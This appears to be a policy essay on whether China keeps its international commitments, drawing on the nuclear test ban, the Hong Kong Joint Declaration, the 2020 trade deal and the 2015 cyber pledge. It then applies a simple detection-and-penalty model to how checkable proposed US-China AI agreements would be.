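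Chinese officials often invoke the "consensus of the two heads of state" (*liangguo yuanshou gongshi*), which the foreign ministry usually translates as "important common understandings". The phrase lets officials present cooperation to a domestic audience as Xi's own decision, and Beijing also uses it to accuse other governments of breaking their leaders' word. But the two sides may never have written down what their leaders agreed, as with Trump's "minimum guardrails" for AI. The phrase also ties the promise to two people, and Trump's term ends in January 2029.

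### What can end one

The most basic reason China's leaders abandon a commitment is that they no longer think it serves China's interests. A treaty can formally stay in force for many years after the cooperation it promised has ended. In 1950, China and the Soviet Union signed a 30-year alliance. They had fallen out by the early 1960s, and their troops fought on the border in 1969, but the treaty remained in force. In April 1979, the NPC Standing Committee decided not to extend it.

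China can also drop a promise by not repeating it. White papers on Taiwan in 1993 and 2000 said that Beijing would not station troops or administrators there after unification, but the 2022 white paper left this out. Beijing considers Taiwan a domestic matter, so this was not a promise to another state, but the omission still shows why a foreign government should compare each new Chinese statement with the previous one.

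China often suspends talks in response to the other side's conduct. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China suspended climate talks with Washington and cancelled several military meetings. In July 2024, it suspended arms control talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. It did not renounce a treaty or an emissions target in either case. Talks and meetings are easier to give up because Beijing can resume them when relations improve, as it did with the climate talks after three months. China is therefore more likely to suspend an AI dialogue in a dispute than a domestic rule that its laboratories already follow.

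The fall of an official seems to affect Chinese commitments less than one might expect. Qin Gang was removed as foreign minister in July 2023. Two years later, according to press reports, the authorities detained Liu Jianchao, head of the Party's International Liaison Department, after he returned from a trip abroad. Many diplomats had expected him to be the next foreign minister. Beijing did not explain either case at the time, and no international commitment is known to have ended because of them. Less than four months after Qin's removal, Xi and Biden agreed to hold talks on AI and restore military contacts.

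Foreign governments lost people they had spent years getting to know, and whatever those people remembered about what a vague text was supposed to mean. Long careers at the top of the diplomatic service have so far limited this damage. Wu points out that Yang Jiechi and Wang Yi were already leading diplomats under Jiang Zemin and chose to accept Xi's authority completely.

### The nuclear test ban

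On 29 July 1996, China carried out its 45th nuclear test since 1964 and announced that it would stop testing from the following day. On 24 September, it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions. *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a Stanford University study, attributes the decision partly to Beijing putting economic development first and wanting a peaceful environment for it.

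The treaty is still not in force, because all 44 states with significant nuclear capabilities in 1996 must ratify it first. China and the United States are among those that have not. Chinese officials have promised for decades to ratify, but in increasingly cautious language:

- In 1999, two weeks after the US Senate rejected the treaty, the arms control chief Sha Zukang said China's ratification was "only a matter of time", according to The Independent.
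- In September 2003, under Hu, an ambassador in Vienna said the government was "doubling" its efforts to ratify as early as possible, according to Dawn's *China assures UN of ratifying CTBT soon*.
- In 2010, the foreign ministry's page on the *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* said only that the government would "continue to promote the ratification".
- In July 2026, under Xi, the spokesperson Mao Ning supported the treaty's "early entry into force" and mentioned preparations at home, but did not mention ratification, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on July 30, 2026*.

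The treaty cannot enter into force without China, so Mao's answer still implies ratification. But it is much weaker than Sha's promise 27 years earlier.

The usual Chinese explanation is American behavior. *US can untie the nuclear knot*, a 2014 opinion article in China Daily, attributed the Chinese legislature's hesitation to Washington's refusal to ratify and noted that the United States had conducted 1,032 nuclear tests. The American record gives this explanation some support. President Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively" but had not pressed for a Senate vote by August 2016, according to *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2016), a history by the Congressional Research Service. In February 2018, the Trump administration announced that it would not seek one, the Arms Control Association reports.

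The two countries failed to ratify for different reasons. President Clinton wanted the treaty, but the Senate blocked it. Jiang, Hu and Xi faced no similar opposition in the legislature, so China has most likely kept its options open on purpose, although resistance from the military may have contributed.

The testing moratorium is a simpler promise, which China made without a vote in the legislature. The foreign ministry says China has always honored it. China Daily's *Holding the line* (2026) presents this record as evidence that Chinese nuclear policy is stable and predictable.

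The United States disputes that record. On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, said China had conducted a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared for others with yields in the hundreds of tons of TNT. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. DiNanno said China had hidden its testing by *decoupling*, which means setting off a device in a large underground cavity to weaken the shock wave.

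Outside evidence does not settle the matter. The organization that monitors the ban detected two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart that day. Its system reliably detects explosions of about 500 tons or more, and both events were far below that, so it could not determine their cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, recorded a signal from the region around Lop Nur, China's old test site, that could have come from an explosion or an earthquake. A 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which Liang cites, estimated that decoupling in rock makes an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller. A 400-ton test would then look like one of 10 to 20 tons.

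The Chinese foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries. Li Song, China's ambassador to international organizations in Vienna, said the monitors had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs). This defence is weaker than it sounds because the events were too small for the monitors to identify. VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, notes that China's denial did not address the seismic events.

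No other government had confirmed the American claim by mid-February, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026). The treaty allows on-site inspections only once it is in force. China and the United States have both failed to ratify it, so both have helped prevent the inspections that could have tested the claim in 2020.

They have since looked for other ways to deal with it. In September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments had been quietly discussing China's nuclear arsenal amid American doubts about China's compliance (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests*, 2026). On 30 September, American scientists set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to get better at detecting decoupled tests (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect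 nuclear*, 2026). A week later, Atwood and Winkie reported that Washington was pushing for each side to visit the other's nuclear sites (*US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, 2026).

China has clearly not resumed the large nuclear tests it carried out before 1996, which would be almost impossible to hide. If the American claim that China has tested in secret is false, China has kept an unratified promise for 30 years under three leaders. If the claim is true, China broke the promise while continuing to repeat it in public. Either way, the moratorium has probably become harder for Beijing to keep, because China is expanding its arsenal and small tests could help it develop new warheads.

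### The Joint Declaration on Hong Kong

Britain and China signed the Joint Declaration in December 1984, and China's full legislature approved it the following April. Britain agreed to return Hong Kong in 1997. China declared that the territory would keep its capitalist system, courts and freedoms under a "high degree of autonomy", and that these policies would remain unchanged for 50 years. The two governments registered the text with the United Nations as a treaty.

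The commitment initially survived the fall of the premier who signed it. Zhao Ziyang lost power in 1989 over the Tiananmen protests and spent the rest of his life under house arrest, but China still wrote the promised policies into a Basic Law for Hong Kong in 1990 and took over the territory in 1997 as agreed.

On 30 June 2017, while Xi was in Hong Kong for the 20th anniversary of the handover, foreign ministry spokesman Lu Kang said that the Sino-British Joint Declaration was a historical document that no longer had any practical meaning and did not bind the central government in its management of Hong Kong. Britain replied that the declaration was a legally binding treaty that remained in force.

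Beijing argues that the treaty arranged the handover, and that Britain's rights and responsibilities ended when the handover was complete. It says China stated its policies toward Hong Kong on its own behalf and made no promise to Britain about them. It also says Hong Kong's autonomy comes from the Basic Law, a Chinese domestic law, so British criticism is interference.

Britain's reading, which relies on the text and the 50-year period, is much stronger. In paragraph 7, both governments agree to implement the preceding declarations, and paragraph 8 makes the declaration and its annexes equally binding. A promise of 50 years of unchanged policies from 1997 would also make little sense in a treaty that lost its force that year. Paragraph 3 helps Beijing, because in it the Chinese government alone declares its policies. The treaty gives Britain no right to supervise Hong Kong, and it does not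 let either side take a dispute to an international court without the other's consent.

Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in June 2020 and rewrote its election rules in March 2021 so that only candidates it considered patriots could stand. Britain then declared China in ongoing non-compliance with the treaty. China denies any breach and has never formally withdrawn.

Writing the promise into domestic law did little to stop this, because the Party controls the NPC Standing Committee, which has the final power to interpret the Basic Law. Beijing's interests had also changed. Hong Kong's economy was nearly a fifth the size of the mainland's in 1997, but less than 3 percent by 2017. The mass protests of 2019 then convinced the leadership that the territory's freedoms threatened national security.

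The treaty worked for about two decades, and few foreign agreements affect the Party's hold on power as directly. But its later history is a warning for agreements on AI, which the leadership also treats as a matter of national security.

### American withdrawals

The United States has abandoned major agreements faster than China in recent years. China stayed in both the Paris Agreement on climate change and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The United States joined the Paris Agreement under President Obama in 2016, left under Trump in 2020 and rejoined under Biden in 2021. Trump's second withdrawal took effect in January 2026. Trump also abandoned the Iran deal in May 2018, less than three years after the United States, China and other powers concluded it with Iran, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to its limits.

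Veto player theory explains this quite well, provided one counts the players separately for joining and leaving:

| Commitment | Whose consent was needed to join | Who could end it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: Paris Agreement | President | President | Joined twice and left twice in ten years |
| US: Iran nuclear deal | President | President | Abandoned after less than three years |
| US: 1972 treaty on missile defences | President and two thirds of the Senate | President, in practice | Ended after 30 years |
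| China: testing moratorium | Party centre | Party centre | Officially kept for 30 years; US alleges a breach in 2020 |
| China: Joint Declaration | Party centre and legislature | No exit clause | Dismissed as history after 32 years |

Obama never asked the Senate to approve the Paris Agreement or the Iran deal, so a later president could withdraw from either one without asking the Senate. Senate approval is not a complete safeguard, because a president can sometimes withdraw alone even from a treaty that many veto players had to accept. President George W. Bush did this in 2002, when he withdrew from the missile defence treaty without asking Congress.

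In some respects, this comparison makes China look more reliable than it is. Staying in the Paris Agreement required little of China because each country sets its own target, and the Iran deal mostly restricted Iran. The Joint Declaration required much more of China, which stopped treating it as binding while denying that it had broken it. The United States at least withdraws openly. Iran also knew of the risk before it agreed to the deal, because Republican senators had warned in a public letter in March 2015 that the next president could revoke it.

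In most years, China is less likely than the United States to abandon a commitment. But other governments know when a US election could change policy, and China has no comparable timetable.

### Xi's tenure and the 2027 congress

In 2018, the legislature removed the presidency's two-term limit. The more important post, general secretary, never had a fixed limit. Xi has held it since November 2012, longer than Jiang or Hu, and will be 74 when the next Party congress meets, probably in autumn 2027. None of the other six members of the Politburo Standing Committee is an obvious successor.

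If Xi stays on, commitments he made personally will probably last as long as he finds them useful. It is harder to predict what would happen to them after a sudden succession. Hu had spent ten years on the Standing Committee before he became general secretary and Xi had spent five, so both had time to learn what their predecessors had promised and why. A successor chosen in a hurry might have much less time to learn this, and might have good reasons to blame unpopular policies on Xi.

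Chinese foreign policy commitments can survive a change of leadership. After Mao died in 1976, his successors arrested his closest allies within a month and reversed much of his economic policy within a few years. But they kept his opening to the United States and established full diplomatic relations in January 1979. The policy survived because it still served their interests, as they needed American help against the Soviet Union even more than Mao had. Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* finds that China's main arms control principles have persisted for 30 years, including its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first.

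Even if Xi remains, the congress could replace the officials who manage his commitments. Wang Yi and He Lifeng will both be over 70, well past the age at which Politburo members used to retire. If both leave, their successors will inherit an AI incident channel whose only published basis is one sentence. They may not know what the two sides said privately when they agreed to it.

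## Whether other states can believe a Chinese commitment

A foreign government must decide whether to rely on a Chinese promise long before seeing how well China keeps it. That decision depends on what China's leaders would gain by breaking the promise, how likely other countries are to notice, and how they would respond.

### When keeping a promise pays

A government that weighs only the consequences keeps a promise when

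*p* × *c* > *g*

where *p* is the chance that others detect a breach, *c* is what the breach costs the government if they do, and *g* is what it gains by cheating.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose China and the United States both promise not to train AI models above a certain size. Chinese leaders value a secret, larger model at 30 units. If the United States found out, it would resume its own training and cut off more chips, and China would lose 100 units. With a 20 percent chance of detection, the expected loss is only 20 units, so China would gain by cheating. American officials can make the same calculation, so they would not believe the promise.

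Party leadership affects the penalty for being caught. An elected government that broke the same promise might also face lawsuits, hearings and lost votes. If those add 60 to the penalty, the expected penalty rises to 0.2 × 160 = 32, and the government keeps its word. China's leaders have less to fear at home. If their domestic penalty is 10, the expected penalty is 0.2 × 110 = 22, and they still cheat.

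Party leadership probably also makes cheating harder to detect, since China has no free press and an engineer who leaks a secret project can go to prison. Other governments can make up for this with inspections. Raising the chance of detection to 30 percent would bring the expected loss from cheating to 33, enough to make the promise believable without any change in Chinese politics.

The calculation is different for people below the leadership. Suppose the leaders want to respect the limit but a laboratory director would gain 30 by exceeding it. Party discipline could end the director's career, a loss of 400. If Beijing has only a 5 percent chance of noticing, the expected loss is 20, so the director cheats, much as the foam makers did with CFC-11.

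Real leaders don't know these numbers, and they may also worry about what a breach would do to their other agreements. Some agreements need no enforcement because neither side gains by breaking them. *Credible Commitments and International Cooperation* (Leeds 2000) uses a game-theoretic model to distinguish these from agreements that need added provisions to change the parties' incentives. Much of the debate about China is over whether its political system can supply the incentives to comply or whether the agreement has to.

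### Three views of a promise from the top

Some people trust Chinese promises because one leadership controls everything. In 1988, the political scientist Robert Putnam distinguished between voluntary defection, when a government chooses to break its word, and involuntary defection, when it can't keep its word because people at home stop it. American presidents have often had trouble with involuntary defection. Woodrow Wilson negotiated the Treaty of Versailles in 1919, and the Senate rejected it. A Chinese leader who has the Party centre's approval faces no comparable obstacle. After China joined the World Trade Organization, Beijing reviewed more than 2,300 national laws and regulations and cut its average tariff from 15.3 to 9.8 percent by 2010. Many ministries and provinces disliked those terms, but none could refuse them. On this view, getting the Party centre to agree is the hard part,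 but once it has agreed, China is a more dependable partner than a divided democracy.

Sceptics reply that a leader with unchecked power to keep a promise can also break it. Their classic example is England before 1688, where lenders were wary of kings because kings could default on their loans. Once Parliament controlled the Crown's finances, the government's debt grew from about £1 million to nearly £17 million in nine years. Economic historians still argue about how much of this was Parliament's doing, but the argument that a ruler may get more by giving up the power to cheat is sound. Peter Cowhey's *Domestic institutions and the credibility of international commitment* (1993), a comparison of Japan and the United States, adds that domestic politics also affects how well foreigners can monitor a country. A Chinese leader can't offer foreigners either binding limits or this kind of monitoring,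 because no court can order Xi Jinping to honour an agreement and no parliamentary committee will publish the evidence if he doesn't.

A third group thinks both sides exaggerate the importance of the political system. They can point to two promises by the Soviet Communist Party, which decided on treaties in its Politburo much as the Chinese party does. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then built the largest secret germ weapons programme in history. In 1987, it signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles that let American inspectors visit its bases and work outside a missile factory, and it destroyed 1,846 missiles by the 1991 deadline. Of the two promises, the party kept only the one that inspectors could check. The comparison isn't perfect, because Mikhail Gorbachev wanted the missile treaty more than Leonid Brezhnev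 had wanted to give up germ weapons, but that is also a difference of interests, which this group says is what matters.

### What research says about autocracies

The academic debate began with threats. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis as a contest in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. A leader who backs down faces *audience costs*, meaning punishment at home for retreating, and these grow as the public confrontation goes on. By accepting that risk, a leader shows that a threat is serious. Fearon concluded from the model, not from data, that democracies should be better at sending such signals, because voters can remove a leader.

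In *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008), the political scientist Jessica Weeks argued that foreigners can believe a leader's commitment even if he doesn't answer to voters, because other members of the elite can punish him for backing down. This requires that the elite can organise against him and disapprove of backing down, and that foreigners can see he is vulnerable. The Soviet elite removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, for example, and Western newspapers had been reporting on his weak position for years.

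Weeks tested this on 1,582 military disputes from 1946 to 1999. She looked at whether the target of a threat or use of force responded with military action of its own, on the theory that targets resist less when they take the challenger seriously. She then divided autocracies into types and controlled for military strength, distance, alliances and the issue in dispute. The estimated chance that the target would resist was:

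| Challenger | Chance that the target resists |
|---|---|
| Stable democracy | About 27% |
| Single-party state | About 27% |
| Military regime | About 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personalist regime | 48% |

In a personalist regime, power belongs to the leader more than to a party or an army. Common signs include the leader personally controlling the security forces and deciding who gets high office.

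Under Hu Jintao, China was fairly clearly a single-party state, which on Weeks's figures foreigners take as seriously as a democracy. Xi chairs the bodies that control the army and the security services, and he has removed most of the senior officers he appointed in 2022. If China is now closer to a personalist regime, the same study suggests that foreigners will take it less seriously than almost any other kind of state. The Party still has institutions that could in principle remove Xi, so China is probably somewhere between the two types. But those institutions make China's commitments more believable only if foreigners can see that he might be removed, and they mostly see him removing other people.

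Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser objected in 2012 that few disputes in the kind of data this study uses involve an explicit threat, so a target's resistance is often weak evidence of whether it believed one. Other critics searched crises since 1945 for leaders who had been punished at home for bluffing and found hardly any. Casey Crisman-Cox and Michael Gibilisco's *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* (2018) estimated each country's audience costs from its behaviour in disputes, without using democracy as a stand-in, and found that other features, including a free press, also matter. That finding is unfavourable to China, where the leadership decides what the public hears about its foreign policy.

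A promise also differs from a threat because people at home may prefer that the leader break it. If Chinese nationalists saw a limit on AI as a humiliating concession to Washington, the leader would gain their support by cheating.

*Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (Weiss 2013) examines how Beijing handled anti-American feeling in two crises. The authorities allowed large protests in 1999, after the US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but prevented them in 2001, after a US EP-3 surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter. Protests are risky for an authoritarian government, and so is suppressing them. Allowing them therefore showed that Beijing would find it hard to give way, while preventing them showed that it wanted a settlement. Weiss found that both choices affected what American officials believed about Chinese resolve.

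Xi could therefore make some promises more believable by accepting visible political damage for them, for example by silencing nationalist critics of an agreement. But he could use the same control over public debate to escape a promise. In a survey experiment published in 2018, Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston found that Chinese respondents objected less to their government backing down in an imaginary crisis if it gave an acceptable reason, such as China's identity as a peaceful nation. A leadership that runs the media can supply such reasons when it wants to.

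Studies of cooperation bear more directly on promises. Leeds (1999), in *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation*, argued that leaders differ in how well they can commit themselves, survive a policy failure and adapt to change. Her model predicted that two democracies, or two autocracies, would cooperate more readily than a democracy and an autocracy. She found support for this in COPDAB, a database of news reports on how states acted toward each other. The United States and China are a mixed pair, so the result is discouraging. But COPDAB covers 1948 to 1978, when many mixed pairs were on opposite sides of the Cold War, so it is hard to separate the effect of their institutions from that of the rivalry.

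Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez compared types of autocracy in *Autocracies and International Cooperation* (2014), using a much larger set of events from 1990 to 2004. They expected single-party states to cooperate most because their leaders answer to a party, find policy harder to change and are easier for foreigners to read. The data mostly supported this expectation. Chyzh's *Can You Trust a Dictator* (2014) compared how different types of autocracy sign and comply with treaties, and concluded that the constraints behind credibility and compliance may not be unique to democracies. The three features Mattes and Rodríguez relied on have probably all weakened in China since Xi took over in 2012.

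Trade also seems to affect cooperation. *What Drives International Cooperation?*, a study of negotiations in the World Trade Organization, found that democracies were more cooperative than other states, both with each other and with various autocracies, but only when the countries traded a lot. This fits the view that interests explain much of why states cooperate, but it doesn't show that institutions are irrelevant.

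A country's clean compliance record may be evidence of caution, because leaders who expect serious consequences for a breach will make fewer and safer promises. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states comply with most treaties because most treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. China's record on easy agreements is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat a limit on its best AI laboratories.

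Autocrats can also accept constraints from abroad. Bilateral investment treaties usually let foreign companies take a government to international arbitration. *Cooperative Autocracies* (Arias, Hollyer and Rosendorff 2018) found that these treaties improve the climate for investment more in autocracies than in democracies, probably because investors already trust the courts in many democracies, so a treaty adds less there. China has signed more than 100 of these treaties.

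Hyde and Saunders (2020), in *Recapturing Regime Type in International Relations*, argue that every government starts with some default level of domestic constraint, usually higher in democracies, and that its leader can then raise or lower it. Autocrats can constrain themselves, but not as easily, as often or as safely. Xi could try to do so on AI by accepting inspectors or automatic penalties. Theirs is the most convincing account of the evidence as a whole, because it explains why autocracies sometimes look as credible as democracies without assuming that they always do. It also means that a label like "single-party state" is less useful than knowing what Chinese leaders have done to ensure that breaking a particular promise would hurt them.

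### The trade deal

The 2019 US-China trade negotiations tested whether a senior Chinese negotiator can speak for the Party centre. Liu He, the vice-premier leading the talks, was a Politburo member and one of Xi's closest economic advisers. After five months, the two sides had a draft of almost 150 pages.

Late on Friday 3 May, Beijing sent back the draft trade agreement with systematic changes. According to Lawder, Mason and Martina (2019), in *China Backtracked on Almost All Aspects of U.S. Trade Deal*, China had deleted its commitments to change its laws from each of the seven chapters. These commitments addressed the complaints that had led the United States to start the trade war, such as the theft of intellectual property. Nakazawa (2019), in *How Xi Jinping's colleagues rejected an 'unequal' trade deal*, reported that the new version had only 105 pages. A week after Beijing returned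 the draft, Trump raised tariffs on $200 billion of Chinese goods.

The China Project's *China backtracked on nearly all aspects of U.S. trade deal* (2019) quotes the US trade representative, Robert Lighthizer, accusing China of "retreating from specific commitments that had already been made". Beijing answered in a white paper that June that negotiators normally propose changes until a text is final. That is formally correct, because China had signed nothing. The six people who described the edits to Lawder and colleagues were all from the American government or private sector, so their account is one-sided. In Lo's *What killed US-China trade talks*, Susan Thornton, a former senior State Department official, gave the narrower explanation that Beijing had removed the details of what it had to do. China may have been willing to take some of those steps but not to publish a text in which Washington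 dictated Chinese law.

Outsiders still can't tell what happened among China's top leaders. Liu may have gone beyond what they had approved, or they may have approved the draft and then changed their minds. Nakazawa's headline suggests that Xi's colleagues objected, which would mean that Xi still needed their support on some questions. But Xi may also have made the decision himself and let others appear responsible. Whichever explanation is right, Liu's rank, which the Americans had treated for months as evidence of approval, was not enough to rely on.

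The agreement that Trump and Liu signed on 15 January 2020 leaves no such doubt, because Liu read out a letter from Xi at the ceremony. China promised to buy at least $200 billion more American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have bought at the 2017 level, for a total of $502.4 billion. According to The Jakarta Post (2022), it bought $288.8 billion. Bown (2022), in *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports*, put this at 57 percent of the commitment. China would have bought about $14 billion more by repeating its 2017 purchases in both years.

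Part of the failure had little to do with Chinese intentions. The pandemic began just as the agreement took effect on 14 February 2020. Oil and gas prices collapsed, so the same volume of energy counted for less, and Boeing couldn't deliver its grounded 737 MAX. The $200 billion target was also ambitious. The Peterson Institute for International Economics (2020), a Washington research institute, noted that the required increase was measured from 2017, before the trade war had reduced trade, so China first had to restore what had been lost. Chad Bown, the economist there who tracked the purchases, told Fortune (2020) that the target was "a bit too aspirational" from the start. But Fortune (2021) reported that the institute also found the pandemic only partly to blame for the first year's shortfall of more than 40 percent.

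China's control over its state companies doesn't explain the pattern well either. State companies are major buyers of both farm goods and energy, but China came closest to its target for farm goods, buying a little over 80 percent of what it had promised, and bought less than 40 percent of the promised energy.

The case suggests that verification alone does not make promises credible. A shortfall was almost certain to be detected, because anyone could compare the targets with monthly customs data from both countries, as *US-China phase one tracker* (Bown, 2021) did. But the consequences of being caught were weak. The agreement had no neutral tribunal, and its main remedy was for one side to suspend its own obligations or raise tariffs, when the United States already had tariffs on most Chinese goods. Washington did not open a formal investigation of China's compliance until October 2025,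 almost four years after the purchase period ended.

China did better on the parts of the deal that required officials to change a rule. In October 2020, the US government reported that China had carried out at least 50 of 57 technical commitments on farm trade, such as approving American meat plants to export to China. The count may be generous, because the election was two weeks away and the Trump administration wanted the deal to look successful. Still, the difference makes sense because officials can approve a meat plant with a signature, whereas an enormous increase in purchases depends on prices, supply and demand as well as on the Party's orders.

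### The pledge against commercial cyber theft

On 25 September 2015, Xi and President Barack Obama announced in Washington that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" cyber theft of business secrets to give its companies an advantage. The pledge was a political commitment that did not provide for inspections. It did not cover ordinary espionage, so a hacker could still steal fighter aircraft plans for the Chinese military without breaking it.

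Xi made the promise under pressure. In May 2014 the United States had charged five PLA officers with hacking American companies, and in August 2015 newspapers reported that Obama was preparing sanctions. Xi then sent Meng Jianzhu, a Politburo member who ran the Party commission overseeing the police and security services, to Washington for four days of talks. Sending Meng was a better sign of the Party centre's approval than sending a diplomat would have been, because his commission oversaw some of the agencies whose conduct was in question.

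In June 2016, the American security company FireEye reported that successful break-ins by 72 groups it believed were based in China had dropped from more than 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten a month by the spring of 2016. FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, and some hackers had probably become better at hiding. A rival company, CrowdStrike, reported attempts to break into seven American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the pledge, the first a day after Xi and Obama spoke.

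The timing is the main reason to doubt that the pledge alone caused the decline. FireEye found that the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the summit. Xi was then reorganising the PLA and punishing corruption in it, and he had his own reasons to stop officers from hacking companies on the side. The criminal charges and the exposure of Chinese groups had also made careless hacking riskier. Most likely, Beijing had already decided to restrain the PLA for these reasons, and then pledged to do so to avoid sanctions.

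By late 2018, American officials were saying that China had broken the agreement. In November, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that China was well beyond its bounds. In December, US prosecutors charged two men with stealing data from more than 45 technology companies and other organisations while working with the Ministry of State Security. China's foreign ministry called the accusations fabricated and denied that China had ever supported such theft.

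The public evidence favours the American account that commercial hacking continued, though it can't establish who ordered a particular theft or for whose benefit. The commitment's wording made that dispute likely. To prove a breach, the United States had to show that the Chinese government knew about the theft and intended to help a company, and the evidence for both is held inside the Chinese state.

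Each of the three views can explain part of this story. If Xi's order is what restrained the PLA so quickly, then control from the top worked. When the theft resumed, no Chinese court or newspaper objected, as sceptics would expect. But changes in the consequences of being caught fit the whole sequence best. China became more careful when the United States was prosecuting PLA officers and threatening sanctions. By 2018, the two countries were in a trade war and the United States was imposing tariffs anyway, partly over the theft of technology, so China had less to lose.

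A similar dispute has started over AI. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to train their models on the outputs of American ones, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, according to Lim and Kok. China called the accusation groundless. The 2015 pledge may not cover this, since a company can do it through ordinary accounts without breaking into anything. A new promise not to "knowingly support" it would be as hard to enforce as the old one.

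### How outsiders can tell what the Party centre has approved

In the trade talks, American negotiators knew Liu He's rank and his position on each chapter, but not whether the Politburo Standing Committee had seen the draft. A government that can't tell whether China's leaders have approved a text has to treat every text with suspicion, so Beijing gets less in return even for promises it means to keep.

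Some evidence is public, but it varies greatly in quality. A sign is hard to fake if Chinese officials couldn't produce it without the Party centre's consent, or if producing it costs China something. Approval also has to be kept separate from the intention to comply, as the purchase targets show. This ranking, which is a judgement based on the cases above, runs from the hardest sign to fake to the easiest:

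| Sign | Evidence that the Party centre approved | Evidence that China means to comply |
|---|---|---|
| China destroys equipment or admits foreign inspectors to a sensitive site | Very strong | Strong, because China pays in advance |
| Regulators issue a binding rule with penalties and punish an important company under it | Strong | Fairly strong |
| The NPC Standing Committee ratifies the text | Very strong | Moderate |
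| Xi makes the specific promise in an official Chinese text | Strong | Moderate |
| The PLA or a security ministry takes part in the talks | Moderate | Weak |
| A Politburo member negotiates or announces the agreement | Moderate | Weak |
| Party newspapers praise the policy | Weak | Weak |
| A negotiator says privately that the leaders agree | Very weak | None |

Ratification is weaker evidence of commitment than a burdensome domestic rule, because the NPC Standing Committee can ratify an agreement that changes nothing. It is still excellent evidence of approval. It is also informative when China signs a treaty but doesn't ratify it for decades, as with the nuclear test ban.

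The wording of a promise by Xi matters more than the fact that he spoke, because he can praise cooperation without accepting any duty. A foreign leader's account of a private conversation cannot replace a Chinese text, as the contradictory reports about the 2026 AI dialogue show. Officials in China can also read a specific sentence in Chinese, which would make it embarrassing to deny later, though censors could remove it.

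The presence of the PLA or the security ministries at least shows that they know what China is offering, though not that they agree. A foreign negotiator can learn more from their absence, because a promise about military laboratories is hard to take seriously if nobody from the military has been present.

Beijing can also learn which signs foreigners watch. If Washington began to treat an article in *People's Daily* as proof of approval, the Party could have one printed the next morning. Dismantling a facility or enforcing a commitment for a year is much harder, so foreign governments should give those signs the most weight.

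### AI promises that need inspection

The condition *p* × *c* > *g* can be applied to individual duties in an AI agreement. China would find some of these duties easy to keep, and other countries would quickly notice if it broke any of several others. The answers in the last column assume that other governments would react to a breach they detected, but the trade deal shows that they may not.

| Duty | How others might detect a breach | Gain from cheating | Believable without inspection? |
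|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge test alerts at any hour | They send an alert and wait | Low | Yes |
| Keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions | They probably couldn't | Low | Mostly |
| Test models for dangerous capabilities before public release | They test the released model | Moderate | Mostly |
| Warn of an AI system that has spread abroad | The victims notice | Moderate | Partly |
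| Report an accident inside a laboratory | Someone leaks it | High | No |
| Limit the size of training runs | They see chip purchases and power use | High | No |
| Stop certain kinds of AI research | Someone leaks it | High | No |
| Limit AI in conventional weapons | They might see it used in a war | High | No |

China's promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons is believable, even though nobody can check it, because China gives up so little by keeping it. This depends on China continuing to feel secure, since a leader who feared that an American first strike would kill the whole command might want a machine to be able to retaliate.

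Foreign laboratories could check a promise about public models. They can run a Chinese model as soon as it is available and see whether it helps a user make a weapon. This works best when the developer publishes the weights. A test would reveal that a company had ignored a danger, but it wouldn't prove that the company had done no testing.

Warnings about a system that has already spread are harder to judge. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that a notification mechanism doesn't require strategic trust, only a recognition that both countries are vulnerable. He is probably right about accidents that also threaten China. Chinese officials also gain little by hiding a problem if they expect the Americans to discover it within hours. Other governments could reasonably expect some warning, but they shouldn't count on a prompt or complete one, since a Chinese official might still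 want to conceal which laboratory was responsible. In the same report, Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, questioned whether the two countries would use the mechanism effectively.

China has an incentive to hide an accident that stays inside a laboratory, because nobody abroad would notice it and reporting it might expose a secret project. Before other countries could rely on China to report such accidents, they would need access to the laboratory's records or protected channels for its employees to report them.

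A limit on training has the highest stakes, because the side that cheats might gain a decisive lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, assumes that Washington and Beijing don't trust each other. Its draft treaty would ban any training run that takes more than 10²⁴ calculations (FLOP) and require approval and monitoring above 10²². The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the ban would cover models no larger than some already published.

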